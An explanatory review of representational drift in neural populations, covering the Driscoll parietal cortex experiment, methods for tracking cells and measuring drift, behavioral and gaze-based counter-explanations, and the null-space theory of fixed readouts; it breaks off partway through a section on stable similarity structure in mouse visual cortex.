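# Representational drift in neural populations under stable behavior

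## What representational drift is and how it is measured

Representational drift is a gradual change in how neurons encode a stimulus, a place or a learned task while the animal's behavior stays the same. A representation is neural activity that varies reliably with something, such as a stimulus, position, action, context, value or goal. Over days and weeks, many of the neurons involved in a memory change, although the memory itself appears from behavior to stay the same. This is hard to reconcile with a common account of memory, in which the same neurons fire each time an animal recalls what it has learned. *Learning continually with representational drift*, a survey by van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), cites reports of drift in rodents, monkeys, songbirds, zebrafish and humans. Some recordings show little or no drift. For instance, position signals stay very stable in bats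 flying a fixed route.

### The parietal cortex experiment

Much of the argument about drift goes back to one experiment on mice. In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) recorded from the posterior parietal cortex, which receives input from several senses and sends output to motor regions. Five mice ran on a ball to move through a virtual T-shaped maze shown on a screen. The walls at the start of the corridor were either white or black. Further along, the walls had the same gray stripes on every trial, so they no longer showed the cue for 2.25 of the maze's 4.5 meters. At the junction, the mouse had to turn left after white and right after black to earn a drop of sweetened milk.

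The mice trained for four to eight weeks. Imaging started only after they had learned the task and continued nearly every day for three to eight weeks. Each session had about 200 trials, with 100 to 300 neurons in view at once. *Causes and consequences of representational drift* (Rule, O'Leary and Harvey, 2019) later reported that accuracy in the experiment stayed above 90% for weeks.

In a separate group of four mice, Driscoll and colleagues tested whether the task depended on parietal cortex by using light to switch on inhibitory neurons there, which quieted the other neurons in the area. Accuracy fell from about 85% to just above the 50% expected from guessing, and it still fell when they repeated the test weeks after the mice had mastered the maze. They warn that silencing one spot can disturb activity elsewhere. The turnover described next therefore happened in a region the mice seem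 to have needed, though the test doesn't show which individual cells they needed.

On any one day, the parietal neurons fired in sequence, each for a short stretch of the maze, and together they covered the whole trial. When the researchers put the same cells in the same order a week or more later, the sequence was largely gone, and a different set of cells covered the maze. The cells that carried information about the trial type (white cue and left turn, or black cue and right turn) also changed. On a given day, about 29% of active neurons carried enough information for a statistical model to identify the trial type better than chance from a single cell's activity, but only about 2% did so on every day that imaging detected them. Cells mostly gained or lost a preference for one trial type, and fewer than 5% switched to the opposite preference.

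The best-known figures for this turnover come from *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020), which reanalyzed the original recordings to study how another brain area could keep reading the neurons' changing activity. Of the neurons with strong location tuning, 60% changed their tuning over two weeks and 80% over the 30 days examined.

The population as a whole, however, looked much the same throughout. The share of cells with a clear peak of activity somewhere in the maze held steady, and so did the overall accuracy with which a new model, fitted each day, could identify the trial type. Differences between mice also persisted, so if one mouse's neurons gave a clearer signal than another's in the first week, they still did in the last.

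A 2013 study had found something similar in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory of places and events. Researchers recorded from mice that visited a familiar track over 45 days, following place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in one particular spot, called the cell's place field. Only about 15 to 25% of the cells with a place field were the same between any two sessions, but the cells that reappeared nearly always fired in their old spot. The parietal experiment went further because some parietal cells moved their peak to a new part of the maze, and because the mice were doing a learned task that depended on the recorded area. Driscoll and colleagues point out that some earlier studies of drift had involved no learned behavior.

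### Following the same neurons for weeks

Measuring drift requires identifying the same neurons in recordings made weeks apart. Calcium imaging detects activity through the calcium that flows into a neuron when it fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike. Driscoll and colleagues injected a virus carrying the gene for a protein that glows more brightly in the presence of calcium. They replaced a disc of skull about three millimeters across with glass and filmed the cells through it with a two-photon microscope, which can pick out single neurons a fraction of a millimeter below the brain's surface. The film yields an estimate of how strongly each cell fires from moment to moment, but it does not reliably show individual spikes.

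To match cells across days, the team first returned the microscope to the same patch of tissue, using the pattern of blood vessels and a red protein in the neurons whose glow does not depend on firing. They then identified that day's cells from scratch by looking for clusters of pixels that brightened and dimmed together. Software paired each cell with earlier ones by position and surroundings, and a person checked the pairs by eye. The team left a cell out on any day when they could not identify it confidently. This procedure is biased against finding drift, because a neuron had to fire at least a little to be found. One that fell completely silent would be missing from the data and not count as a change.

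Other groups mount a miniature microscope on the animal's head so that it can walk freely. *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory* reports recordings of more than 1,000 hippocampal neurons per mouse, made this way every other day for two weeks. Researchers lose track of some cells between sessions. *A manifold neural population code for space in hippocampal coactivity dynamics* reports that just over half of the cells could be identified again after a two-week gap, and more after shorter gaps. Comparisons across weeks therefore rely on the neurons that remain identifiable, which may not be a random sample.

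The older method is to leave fine electrodes in the brain. They pick up spikes directly and with precise timing, and researchers tell neighboring neurons apart mainly by the shape of their spikes. However, an electrode can shift slightly and begin to record a different cell. The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain*, a piece of science journalism, reports that many neuroscientists blamed this problem, or faulty analysis, when several teams first saw drift nearly two decades ago. Electrode recordings, like imaging, have since found evidence of drift. In one study the article describes, a team recorded for 32 days from the piriform cortex of mice, an area that processes smell. The individual cells that responded to an odor changed, but the team could identify the odor from the whole set of recorded cells.

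### Three ways to measure the change

The most direct way to measure drift is to look at tuning, the relation between one neuron's activity and a variable such as position. A parietal neuron's average activity, plotted against distance along the maze, forms a curve that often has a peak. Driscoll and colleagues checked whether cells with a clear peak on one day had a peak within 70 centimeters of the same place on a later day. Over several weeks, the probability of finding one fell toward the level they got by shuffling the cells' identities.

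Some of that change is noise. To measure how much, they compared odd-numbered and even-numbered trials within a single session, which were separated by almost no time. Only about 83% of peaks agreed. By the same criteria, roughly one peak in six would appear to change even without drift, so readers need this kind of baseline to interpret a turnover figure.

A tuning curve can also shift because the animal has started to run differently. To control for this, the team fitted each cell with a model that predicted its activity jointly from position, trial type, running speed, turning, rewards and the pauses between trials. They then applied one day's model to another day's data. If a neuron followed running speed and the mouse had only changed its pace at some point in the maze, the old model should still work, but for most cells it failed. After about 20 days, a neuron that its model had described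 well at the outset was more likely to have lost or switched its relation to these variables than to have kept it, and only about 7% stayed consistent throughout.

Drift measured from single-cell tuning depends on which variable the researcher chose, however carefully the tuning is fitted. *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* describes an experiment in which mice saw both simple striped patterns and a natural movie over many weeks. Responses to the stripes were highly consistent, but many of the same neurons responded less stably to the movie. It therefore makes little sense to give a neuron's rate of drift without naming the stimulus or task. Driscoll and colleagues similarly concede that parietal activity might be stable with respect to some internal variable they did not track.

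The second measure uses the whole recorded population at once. Researchers list the activity of every neuron at one place in the maze. This list is called a population vector, and for 200 neurons it has 200 numbers. They then correlate the lists from different days. A correlation near 1 means that the neurons that were most active before are still the most active, while one near 0 means that the first list doesn't help predict the second. Correlating every pair of sessions gives a grid, and averaging the correlations between sessions the same number of days apart gives a curve that falls as drift accumulates. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* contains such grids and curves for four cortical regions side by side, a comparison that would be hard to make cell by cell.

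A single correlation is convenient, but it mixes different kinds of change. A place cell that keeps firing in the same spot, but half as strongly, lowers the correlation, and so might a cell whose field has moved. The review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* describes hippocampal recordings made in the same box over two and a quarter days. The population's firing rates moved steadily away from those of the first session, while example cells varied in rate without moving their fields. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* describes a similar pattern in place cells that drop in and out over weeks. These changes reflect how active the cells are and do not depend on the positions they encode.

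Population correlations can also hide structure that survives drift. Several studies of the mouse hippocampus have found that maps of one environment, recorded at different times, differ as much by such measures as maps of two different environments. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* reviews those studies and concludes that the hippocampus still distinguishes contexts, although the correlations alone would suggest that the animal's brain no longer distinguishes the same room at a later time from a different room. The correlations don't measure how the population vectors for different places and contexts relate to one another, and those relations can stay the same even when every vector changes.

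The third measure is closest to the practical question of whether the signal is still usable. A readout is whatever turns population activity into an output, and it may be a downstream neuron or a statistical model. A decoder is a readout of the statistical kind: a researcher fits it to recorded activity so that it estimates some variable, such as where the mouse is. The usual choice is a linear decoder, which is just a weighted sum:

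estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_N z_N

Here z₁ to z_N are the activity levels of the N neurons at one moment, and w₁ to w_N are weights chosen to make the estimate as close as possible to the true value on a set of example trials. For a choice between two options, the researcher adds a cutoff, and the decoder answers left if the estimate is above it and right if it is below. Rule and colleagues prefer linear decoders because a single downstream neuron receiving input from a few hundred parietal neurons could plausibly do something similar, with the strengths of its connections, or synapses, as the weights.

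To measure drift, the researcher fits a decoder's weights on one day, freezes them, and tests this fixed readout on another day. In the parietal data, accuracy declined as the interval grew, and it was higher when the decoder used 100 neurons than when it used 30. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports a decline at an early stage of smell processing. The researchers imaged 126 neurons in four mice at two time points, four weeks apart. In awake animals, a decoder identified the odor correctly 52% of the time on data from the same time point and 33% of the time on data from four weeks away, which was still much better than chance.

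The brain can keep the information even when an old decoder loses accuracy. In an invented example with two neurons, neuron A fires at 6 on left trials and 1 on right trials on day 1, and neuron B does the reverse. A decoder fitted that day subtracts B from A and gets +5 for left and −5 for right, so with a cutoff at zero it is always correct. By day 20, A fires at 1 on every trial, while B has not changed. The old decoder now gets 0 on left trials, which is exactly the cutoff, so it can only guess on those, and its overall accuracy falls to about 75%. But B alone still separates the trials perfectly, so a newly fitted decoder could be correct on every trial. This is why careful studies report the accuracy of both the old decoder and a newly fitted one. If only the old decoder's accuracy drops, the code has changed but the information is still there.

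Decoding can also understate drift. Telling left from right is easy, so a decoder may still do it above chance after three weeks even if most individual neurons have changed. This is especially likely when cells mostly gain or lose a preference and seldom reverse it, as in parietal cortex.

### What counts as drift

Learning and forgetting can also produce change by these measures. Van der Veldt and colleagues define drift as change in the neural representation of a task without change in performance on that task, and they require the change to accumulate and not return to its starting point. They call the change learning if performance improves along with it and forgetting if performance gets worse.

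The parietal mice pass the performance test fairly well. They were near perfect on the first few trials of each day, so they probably weren't forgetting the task overnight and relearning it. To see how learning affected the neural code, Driscoll and colleagues also taught two of the mice a third wall pattern and then a fourth, each with its own correct turn. The code changed somewhat faster than usual within a session, while activity kept changing at about its old rate across days. Two mice are thin evidence, but this suggests that the day-to-day change was not simply the result of overt new learning.

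The requirement that change accumulate excludes ordinary fluctuation. A neuron may fire less one day because the animal is inattentive, because the cell is temporarily less excitable, or because synapses release their chemical signals partly at random, then return to normal the next. Distinguishing such a fluctuation from a change in tuning takes a series of recordings, not just two. If the differences come only from fluctuations that die away within a day or two, activity on day 30 should resemble activity on day 1 about as well as activity on day 5 does. If change accumulates, the resemblance keeps falling as the interval grows, as it did in parietal cortex. Individual cells may stop responding and later respond again, as long as the activity of the population as a whole keeps growing less similar to what it was at the start.

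Drift also differs from the rapid change in neural activity within a trial. As a mouse runs down the corridor, groups of parietal neurons become active in turn, so the population vector is different at every step. This sequence represents the task, and it repeats in much the same order on the next trial. Drift is the slow replacement of this sequence, which researchers can see only by comparing activity at the same point in the maze on different days.

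Van der Veldt and colleagues put their definition into a simple formula. Treat the brain as a network of layers in which the activity of layer l depends on the layer before:

h_l = h_{l−1} · w_l + ε

Here h_l is the activity in layer l, w_l is the strength of the synapses leading into it, and ε is noise that reverts to its average. Drift is then a change in h_l caused by changes in the synapses while the network's inputs and outputs stay the same. Most recordings can't show that a change meets this definition. Driscoll and colleagues recorded activity, not synapses, and inferred a lasting change from its persistence. The definition also requires identical inputs and outputs, which living animals almost never provide, as van der Veldt and colleagues acknowledge. For example, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) found in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* that the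 way people's gaze moved over natural images changed more as more weeks passed between sessions. "Unchanged performance" is also a loose condition, because it covers only what the experimenter scored. A tally of correct turns would miss many small differences in how a mouse does the task.

The Transmitter reports that researchers still disagree on what "representation" and "drift" mean, and that a meeting of roughly 100 neuroscientists devoted to drift reached little consensus about what it is. David Leopold of the US National Institute of Mental Health complained there that the term attracts people who study fundamentally different processes and then talk past each other. He has a point, since a definition based on unchanged performance doesn't specify a cause and could cover several. But that neutrality is an advantage when asking whether a signal stays usable, because a decoder with outdated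 weights fails in the same way whatever made them outdated.

The parietal recordings leave two questions open. The first is what kept the behavior stable, since the mice made the same correct turns for weeks while the activity behind those turns was being replaced. Neither the turnover figures nor the silencing test answers this. The second is whether signals for an animal's goal drift at the same rate as signals for trial type. Driscoll and colleagues decoded trial type, which combines a cue and a turn, rather than what the animal was trying to get. If a researcher fits a decoder to activity that varies with an animal's goal, the animal's steady behavior cannot show whether the decoder will still identify the goal a month later.

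## The view that apparent drift comes from behavior, sensing or recording

Some researchers doubt that the code really changes in experiments like the parietal one. They think either the recordings no longer come from the same cells, or the animals run, look or pay attention differently even though they perform just as well. If that explains most drift, the brain has little instability to cope with. A decoder for an animal's goal could then keep working for months, as long as the researcher tracked the same cells and accounted for changes in the animal's behavior.

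### Lost and mistaken cells

A correlation between two days is accurate only if each neuron is matched to itself. If the software pairs a cell on day 30 with its neighbor on day 1, and the two have unrelated tuning, that pair adds nothing to the correlation. When a share m of the pairs are wrong in this way, the measured correlation is roughly (1 − m) times the true one. These errors look like drift only if they become more common as the gap between recordings grows, which is plausible because tissue can shift and electrodes can move a little more each week. Losing a cell has a similar effect, because a neuron that slips out of focus looks like one that has stopped responding unless someone notices and excludes it.

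In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters and colleagues (2026) followed six mice through a figure-eight maze over 47 days. The correlation averaged 0.47 between neighboring sessions and 0.12 between the sessions furthest apart. By the same formula, for mismatching alone to cause that fall, about three-quarters of the pairs at the longest gap would have to be wrong, even if every pair between neighboring sessions was right. The software could match about half the cells between any two sessions, however far apart they were. A drop in that share over longer gaps would have suggested a matching problem, but a steady share doesn't prove that the matches were correct.

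A better test is to look in the same cells for something that should stay the same. Marks and Goard (2021) did this in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*. Twelve mice with their heads fixed in place watched two displays about once a week for five to seven weeks. One display showed gratings (striped patterns) at 12 orientations, and the other was a 30-second natural movie played 30 times per session. A person inspected every cell in every session, and 4,143 of 5,689 met the quality standard. About a fifth of the cells responded to both displays.

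For each cell and each display, Marks and Goard calculated a drift index:

index = (C_within − C_between) / (C_within + C_between)

C_within is the correlation between a cell's responses on different trials of one session, and it serves as the baseline for noise. C_between is the same correlation across two sessions. The index is 0 if the cell responds as consistently across weeks as it does within a day, and approaches 1 if its responses are consistent within a day but unrelated across weeks.

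Among cells that responded to both displays, the index was higher for the movie in every later session. For 96% of the cells with a preferred orientation on the first day, the preference stayed within one step, out of 12, over four to six weeks. A typical cell fired at two or three moments in the movie, and about 54% of these bursts kept their strength from the first two sessions to the last two, compared with about 73% for gratings.

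If the software had confused a cell with its neighbor, the cell should usually have lost both its preferred orientation and its response to the movie. A cell that had died or slipped out of view should also have lost both. Recording errors therefore cannot explain why the same cells kept their preferred orientation while their response to the movie changed. A few of the mice showed little or no difference between the displays, but the pattern also appeared in four further mice that Marks and Goard imaged through thinned bone. This method avoids opening the skull, so inflammation from surgery is unlikely to have been responsible.

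### Running and arousal

Even when no cells are lost from the recording, a change in the animal's behavior can look like drift. Imagine four neurons that fire at 6, 4, 2 and 0 when a resting mouse sees a certain frame of a movie. Running raises the third neuron's activity by up to 4, depending on how much the mouse runs, and doesn't affect the others. If the mouse rests on day 1 and runs at a moderate pace on day 15, the third neuron rises to 4, and the correlation between the two days' activity is 0.92 instead of 1. If the mouse runs harder on day 30, the third neuron rises to 6 and the correlation with day 1 drops to 0.73. The neurons still respond to the movie in the same way, but a researcher who ignores the change in running will report drift.

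Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, looked for this effect in public recordings from the Allen Brain Observatory that other researchers had already used to document drift. Mice watched a 30-second movie in two blocks more than an hour apart, with 10 or 30 repeats per block depending on the dataset. Electrodes recorded spikes in the visual cortex and other areas. The recordings also included running speed and pupil size, which tends to grow with arousal.

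Responses to the movie were less similar between blocks than within them, as earlier analyses had found. But the drop was largest in the mice whose pupils changed the most between blocks, and responses stayed similar in mice whose behavior stayed about the same. In the hippocampus, the correlation between blocks fell even though cells there had, on average, almost no reliable response to the movie. Someone looking only at correlations could have reported drift in a representation of the movie that didn't exist.

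Sadeh and Clopath also asked how behavior contributes to the signal. If arousal amplified a neuron's response to the movie, the neurons that followed the movie most reliably should also be the most affected by arousal. They found no such relation, which fits the additive arrangement in the four-neuron example. The effect of running was also fairly consistent. Most neurons that fired more during running in the first block did so again in the second, so a decoder that took running speed as an extra input could, in principle, correct for much of this change without being refitted.

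The analysis is strong evidence that behavior can cause a large drop in similarity within hours, but weaker evidence about changes over weeks. Although Sadeh and Clopath found that the passage of time contributed little, an hour is too short for much slow drift to build up. Arousal could cause the long declines described in the previous section only if it kept changing in one direction. A mouse might grow steadily calmer as it gets used to the apparatus, but it is less obvious why this would continue for months.

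They did find that mice ran more and had wider pupils in the second block of the natural movie than in the first, while the changes for gratings were not significant. Behavior might therefore explain why responses to movies look less stable than responses to gratings. Marks and Goard had checked for this by filming the pupils of four of their mice. Pupil size changed by similar amounts across sessions for the two displays, and individual mice showed no clear link between pupil size and drift. Because the sample was so small, this makes arousal an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

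Preferred orientation offers another test of this view, because running changes how strongly visual neurons fire but has a negligible effect on which orientation they prefer. In *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, preferred orientations still drifted over several days. The researchers estimated how much running and arousal could have affected each change, and leaving out the most affected half hardly altered the overall drift. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the stable responses to gratings that Marks and Goard found, because a shift smaller than one of their 12 steps would have counted as stable.

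### Where the eyes go

A slow change in where an animal looks is harder to rule out as an explanation for apparent drift. It could alter responses to movies but not to gratings, which is the pattern Marks and Goard observed. A grating repeats across the screen, so a mouse that looks slightly further left still sees the same stripes. In a movie, the same eye movement puts a different part of the scene in each neuron's receptive field.

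Yuan and colleagues tested whether gaze changes in this way. Fourteen adults looked freely at photographs for five seconds each, in six sessions over about three weeks. Each person saw 260 photographs, 80 of which appeared in every session. For each photograph, the researchers mapped where the person had looked and measured how far they would have to shift one session's map to match another's.

With repetition, people's gaze became more concentrated. The maps of their eye fixations also grew slightly less alike as more sessions separated them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between two maps rose by 0.007 for each additional session between them, and this separation explained only about 0.12% of the variation in distance. The trend is probably real, because shuffling the fixations among sessions removed it.

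To see how such a shift in gaze could affect neural activity, Yuan and colleagues dimmed the parts of each photograph that a person had looked at less. They fed the result to CORnet-S, an artificial neural network whose four stages correspond to areas of the primate visual system. They kept its weights fixed, so any change in its activity had to come from the input. In all four stages, activity in two sessions was less similar the further apart the sessions were. In this simulation, a shift in gaze alone was therefore enough to change the network's activity progressively.

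The team recorded no brain activity, so it is unknown how much real drift this explains. The simulation could understate the effect, because a real eye movement shifts the whole image across the retina, whereas the photographs in the simulation stayed in place and only varied in brightness.

The idea bears most directly on the human visual cortex. Roth and Merriam (2023), in *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, analyzed brain scans of eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs in 30 to 40 sessions over a year. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks neural activity indirectly through blood oxygen and divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. For every voxel in the primary visual cortex, the researchers fitted a model that predicted the response from the orientation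 and fineness of the patterns in the photograph, then tested each session's model on the other sessions.

In all eight people, the predictions got worse as the sessions got further apart. The decline disappeared once Roth and Merriam subtracted each voxel's average response in each session. The drift was therefore in the baseline level of activity, which rose in some voxels and fell in others. They found no sign of a change in which patterns a voxel preferred, and the relative differences between responses to different photographs also stayed stable. This is a milder form of drift than the turnover in parietal cortex. However, a voxel combines the activity of many neurons, so if they changed their preferences independently, the changes would largely cancel out.

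Roth and Merriam could not check whether gaze was responsible, because the eye-tracking data were inadequate. Participants were supposed to look at the center of the screen, but some probably looked around during the three seconds that each photograph was visible. The gaze shift that Yuan and colleagues measured does not fit this case especially well, though, because it developed as people saw the same photographs again and again, and Roth and Merriam's participants saw each one at most three times. Falling arousal, which Roth and Merriam also consider, is at least as good a candidate. Participants may have relaxed as they got used to the scanner, and an additive effect of arousal would shift the baseline.

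The mouse experiments also provide some evidence against the gaze explanation. Marks and Goard showed three mice the displays on day 0 and not again until day 42. Responses to the movie still drifted more than responses to gratings, although the mice had no chance to grow steadily more familiar with the movie. In two other mice, they used a scrambled version of the movie with no recognizable objects. Responses drifted about as much as before, and it is hard to see what a mouse would learn to look at in such a display. They also tracked eye position in four mice, and its average changed very little. Yuan and colleagues object that averages can hide finer changes in what an animal looks at, and mouse eye movements are difficult to measure precisely. These experiments make a gradual change in viewing habits less likely but do not rule out small, unexplained eye shifts.

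### Bats that repeat their flights

The best example for this view outside vision comes from Liberti and colleagues (2022), who found stable place codes in the hippocampus of bats that repeatedly flew the same paths. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, a 2025 modeling paper, cites recordings from freely flying bats alongside Sadeh and Clopath's analysis when presenting the case that behavior is a source of drift.

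Bats are useful for testing this view because they repeat their flights almost exactly. In *Neural representation of human experimenters in the bat hippocampus*, four bats flew to two people to take fruit from their hands, making about 217 flights each per session. Nobody trained them to follow particular routes, yet they flew the same ones so precisely that the researchers called the behavior a natural "behavioral clamp." The experiment was about how neurons respond to different people and did not measure drift, but this kind of repetition lets researchers compare nearly identical flights on different days with fewer statistical corrections for route and speed.

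A mouse exploring a box moves less consistently than a bat flying a favorite route. The map of where one of the mouse's place cells fires averages over many speeds and directions, and that mixture can change unnoticed from week to week. Still, a stable code in bats does not prove that the mouse code would be stable if mice behaved as consistently. The species may differ, and flying a favorite route may engage the hippocampus differently from running through a maze. Testing this would require making mice behave more consistently.

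### Mice in a controlled world

Climer, Davoudi and colleagues did something close to that in *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025). They imaged cells in the hippocampus while mice ran on a treadmill through a virtual track. *Memories Of Places “Drift” In The Brain* (Simmons, 2025) describes five screens around each mouse, a nose cone that supplied air with a constant pine scent, and white noise that masked other sounds. The team put the nose cone and the water spout in the same position every day.

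The place cells drifted anyway. Simmons quotes the paper's count for six mice that spent five consecutive days in an identical environment. Of the 391 place cells identified on day 1, only 164 (41.9%) had the same place fields on day 5. Some of the other 227 probably failed to match because of noise, as some parietal peaks did even within a single session, so not all of the 58% should count as drift. Two in five of these place cells did keep their fields for five days, although Daniel Dombeck, the senior author, says in University of Illinois' *Map-making neurons change even in familiar settings, study finds* that the same experience involves different neurons every time.

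Climer and colleagues' more important result, which doesn't depend on that count, is that differences in the sensory environment or in behavior did not detectably change the rate of drift. The team varied conditions such as the brightness of the screens and the strength of the scent. If small, accidental differences between days were the main cause of drift, larger ones should have made the cells drift faster. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, and a treadmill cannot hold a mouse's attention constant. But Dombeck told Simmons that he had been sure the controlled setup would reveal more stable memories, which it did not.

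A cell's excitability, or how readily it fires, best predicted its drift. More excitable place cells drifted less, which may be a clue to the cause of drift. Part of this relation could come from measurement, because a cell that fires more gives a clearer estimate of its place field. Marks and Goard found a similar pattern in visual cortex, where neurons with stronger responses were slightly more stable.

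The figure-eight maze gives an estimate of how much behavior contributes over a longer period. A robotic headstage carried the microscope and moved with the mouse, and it recorded position, speed, acceleration and the force with which the animal pushed. Peters and colleagues described the fall in similarity between sessions with an exponential curve:

similarity = A · e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the number of sessions between two recordings, A is the starting similarity, and τ is the number of sessions it takes for similarity to fall to about 37% of A. In the raw data, τ was 9.5 sessions, or about 33 days. After the researchers statistically removed the change that tracked changes in measured behavior, τ was 11.35 sessions, or about 40 days. Measured behavior thus accounted for about a sixth of the rate of decline. Neural activity also did not change most in the places in the maze where the animals'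 behavior changed most.

This estimate is still open to objection. The task changed slightly after session 10, when the reward moved from the left side of the maze to the right. The headstage did not measure gaze, whisker movements or arousal. Peters and colleagues found that when one cortical region drifted more than its curve predicted between two sessions, the other regions tended to do so too, even after the correction for behavior. They interpret this as coordinated drift, but a change in arousal or a slightly blurred image on a particular day would probably also affect all four regions together.

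### How much drift remains

Few specialists now think that drift is just a recording error. The Transmitter covered a four-day meeting on drift, held in April at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. Before the talks, five of the roughly 100 attendees voted that drift was largely a measurement artifact or the product of weak statistics or poor analysis. By the end, nobody definitely held that view. The vote is only informal evidence, since people who doubt that drift exists may be less likely to attend a meeting about it. It also mainly concerned measurement and analysis, so someone could reject those explanations and still think behavior matters a great deal.

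David Leopold told The Transmitter that it may not make sense to expect unchanging responses under stable conditions, because the brain's job is to adapt even when no formal learning is going on. He was unenthusiastic about calling every such change representational drift. His objection is a good reason not to look for a single percentage of drift that behavior explains, because different events can lower a similarity score. A mouse may become more alert over an hour, a person's visual cortex may change its baseline over a year, or a place cell may move its field.

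The sceptics have a good case for the first two. Arousal can explain much of the drop in similarity over an hour or so. It could plausibly explain the baseline shifts in people too, but nobody has measured whether it does. Gaze may add to the drift in responses to movies and photographs, but how much is still unknown.

The case for this view is much weaker for place cells and parietal neurons that gain, lose or move their tuning. Most of the parietal neurons still changed after researchers accounted for running speed and turning. Measured behavior explained only about a sixth of the decline in the figure-eight maze, and tight control of sights, smells and running did not stop drift in virtual reality. Unmeasured behavior could explain the rest, but it would have to change steadily for weeks without harming performance and alter where in a maze a cell fires as well as how strongly. Until someone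 identifies such a behavior, the best interpretation is that most of this turnover is a real change in the neural code.

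## The view that a fixed readout is unaffected by drift

If most of this turnover is real, something must keep behavior stable despite it. One proposal is that nothing downstream has to change. A population has many more neurons than a task has variables, so its activity can change greatly without changing the weighted sum that a downstream neuron computes from it. Rule and colleagues credit the idea to Rokni and colleagues (2007), Druckmann and Chklovskii (2012) and other theorists. On this view, a decoder for an animal's goal could keep working for months with its original weights, even if many of its input neurons changed their tuning.

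### When a change has no effect

Write the weights of a readout as a list w and the population vector as a list r. The output is

y = w · r

which is the weighted sum of a linear decoder in shorter notation. If the activity changes by Δr and the weights stay the same, the output changes by w · Δr. The change is therefore harmless when

w · Δr = 0

The null space of a readout consists of all the directions in which population activity can change without altering the output. A direction in which a change does alter the output is called a coding dimension. If the readout is a single weighted sum of the activity of 200 neurons, the null space has 199 dimensions. With ten independent weighted sums, it still has 190.

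In an example with two neurons, condition A evokes activity of (4, 0) relative to baseline and condition B evokes (0, 4). A readout with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second neuron's activity from the first's, so it outputs 4 for A and −4 for B. If both neurons become more active by 3 in both conditions over several weeks, A will evoke (7, 3) and B will evoke (3, 7). All four activity values change, but the outputs are still 4 and −4.

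If drift only added random activity to 200 neurons, nearly all of it would fall in the null space. A random change as large as the whole difference between two conditions would typically shift the output by only about 7% of that difference (one divided by the square root of 200). But drift also removes activity. When a parietal neuron that preferred left turns loses its preference, the readout loses part of the signal it was using, however large the null space is. The proposal therefore holds only if the old signal persists while other activity changes around it.

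Some changes are only partly harmful because they shift both outputs by the same amount. If activity rises by 5 in both conditions, but only in the first neuron, the outputs become 9 and 1. They are as far apart as before, but a cutoff at zero now puts both on the same side. Moving the cutoff would fix the readout without changing its weights. The drift that Roth and Merriam found in human visual cortex could be of this kind, since each voxel's baseline changed while its preferences stayed the same.

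### Rotation keeps the geometry and breaks the readout

Suppose that drift instead rotates both population vectors by 90 degrees. A then evokes (0, 4) and B evokes (−4, 0). The distance between them is still about 5.7, but the fixed readout now returns −4 for both, so it can no longer tell the conditions apart. A readout that had rotated with the activity, with weights (1, 1), would still return 4 for A and −4 for B, so no information has been lost.

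Representational geometry is the pattern of distances and angles between the population vectors for different conditions. A rotation preserves all of it. Preserved geometry therefore shows that some readout could do the task as well as before, but that readout may need different weights from the old one. With more than two neurons, a rotation can also leave a particular readout unaffected, if it only turns directions in that readout's null space. The geometry doesn't show whether a rotation meets this condition.

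A fixed readout can also give the same outputs when the geometry changes. If drift adds (3, 3) to condition A and leaves B unchanged, the outputs remain 4 and −4, but the distance between the two vectors grows from about 5.7 to 7.1.

Recent theory makes the same distinction. Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, ask which few numbers are enough to predict how well a network performs as it learns. In their simplest case, a single unit with D weights, w, learns to imitate a "teacher" with weights w*. If the inputs are random, performance on new inputs depends on only two numbers:

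Q = (w · w) / D and R = (w · w*) / D

Q measures the size of the learner's weights, and R measures how far they extend in the teacher's direction. Changing the weights does not affect performance if Q and R stay the same, however many weights change.

For wide networks with several layers, the relevant numbers include a similarity matrix for each layer. Its entry for two inputs x and x′ is

Φ(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ φᵢ(x) φᵢ(x′)

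where φᵢ(x) is the response of neuron i to input x, and the sum runs over all N neurons. In the two-neuron example, Φ(A, A) is 8 and Φ(A, B) is 0. The 90-degree rotation, which ruins the readout, leaves both entries as they were. Adding (3, 3) to both conditions, which is harmless, raises them to 29 and 21. A researcher who judged the readout by the similarity matrix would get both cases wrong.

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues point out that similarity matrices stay the same when the code rotates, and that overlaps with the directions that matter for the task stay the same when activity changes in the null space. They add that rotation allows the single-neuron code to reorganize completely without affecting behavior. That is true only if the weights leading out of each layer rotate with the code. The weights in their models keep learning, so the theory describes an adaptive readout.

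They also show that similarity matrices for activity are generally not enough to predict performance over the course of learning. Predicting performance also requires information about the output itself and similarity matrices for gradients, which measure how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each neuron. A stable similarity matrix for activity is therefore good evidence about the code but incomplete evidence about performance.

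The theory is practical for long experiments because researchers can estimate its summary statistics from a different sample of neurons each day, provided the sample is large enough. This works because the statistics are averages over neurons. But a readout assigns its weights to particular neurons, so a measure that stays the same when different neurons are sampled cannot show whether the old weights would still work.

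### Stable similarities in visual cortex

Deitch, Rubin and Ziv (2021), in *Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex*, found this kind of stable geometry in public recordings from the Allen Brain Observatory, the same collection that Sadeh and Clopath later examined for effects of arousal. The imaging data covered nearly 60,000 neurons in six visual areas. Mice watched the same 30-second movie ten times in each of three sessions on different days.

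The researchers cut the movie into 30 one-second pieces and computed a population vector for each. They then correlated the vectors for every pair of pieces, which gave a 30-by-30 grid for each session. Over days, the population vectors for the same piece of the movie became less alike, but the grids stayed much the same. If two moments of the movie evoked similar activity in the first session, they tended to do so in the last, though the activity itself had changed.

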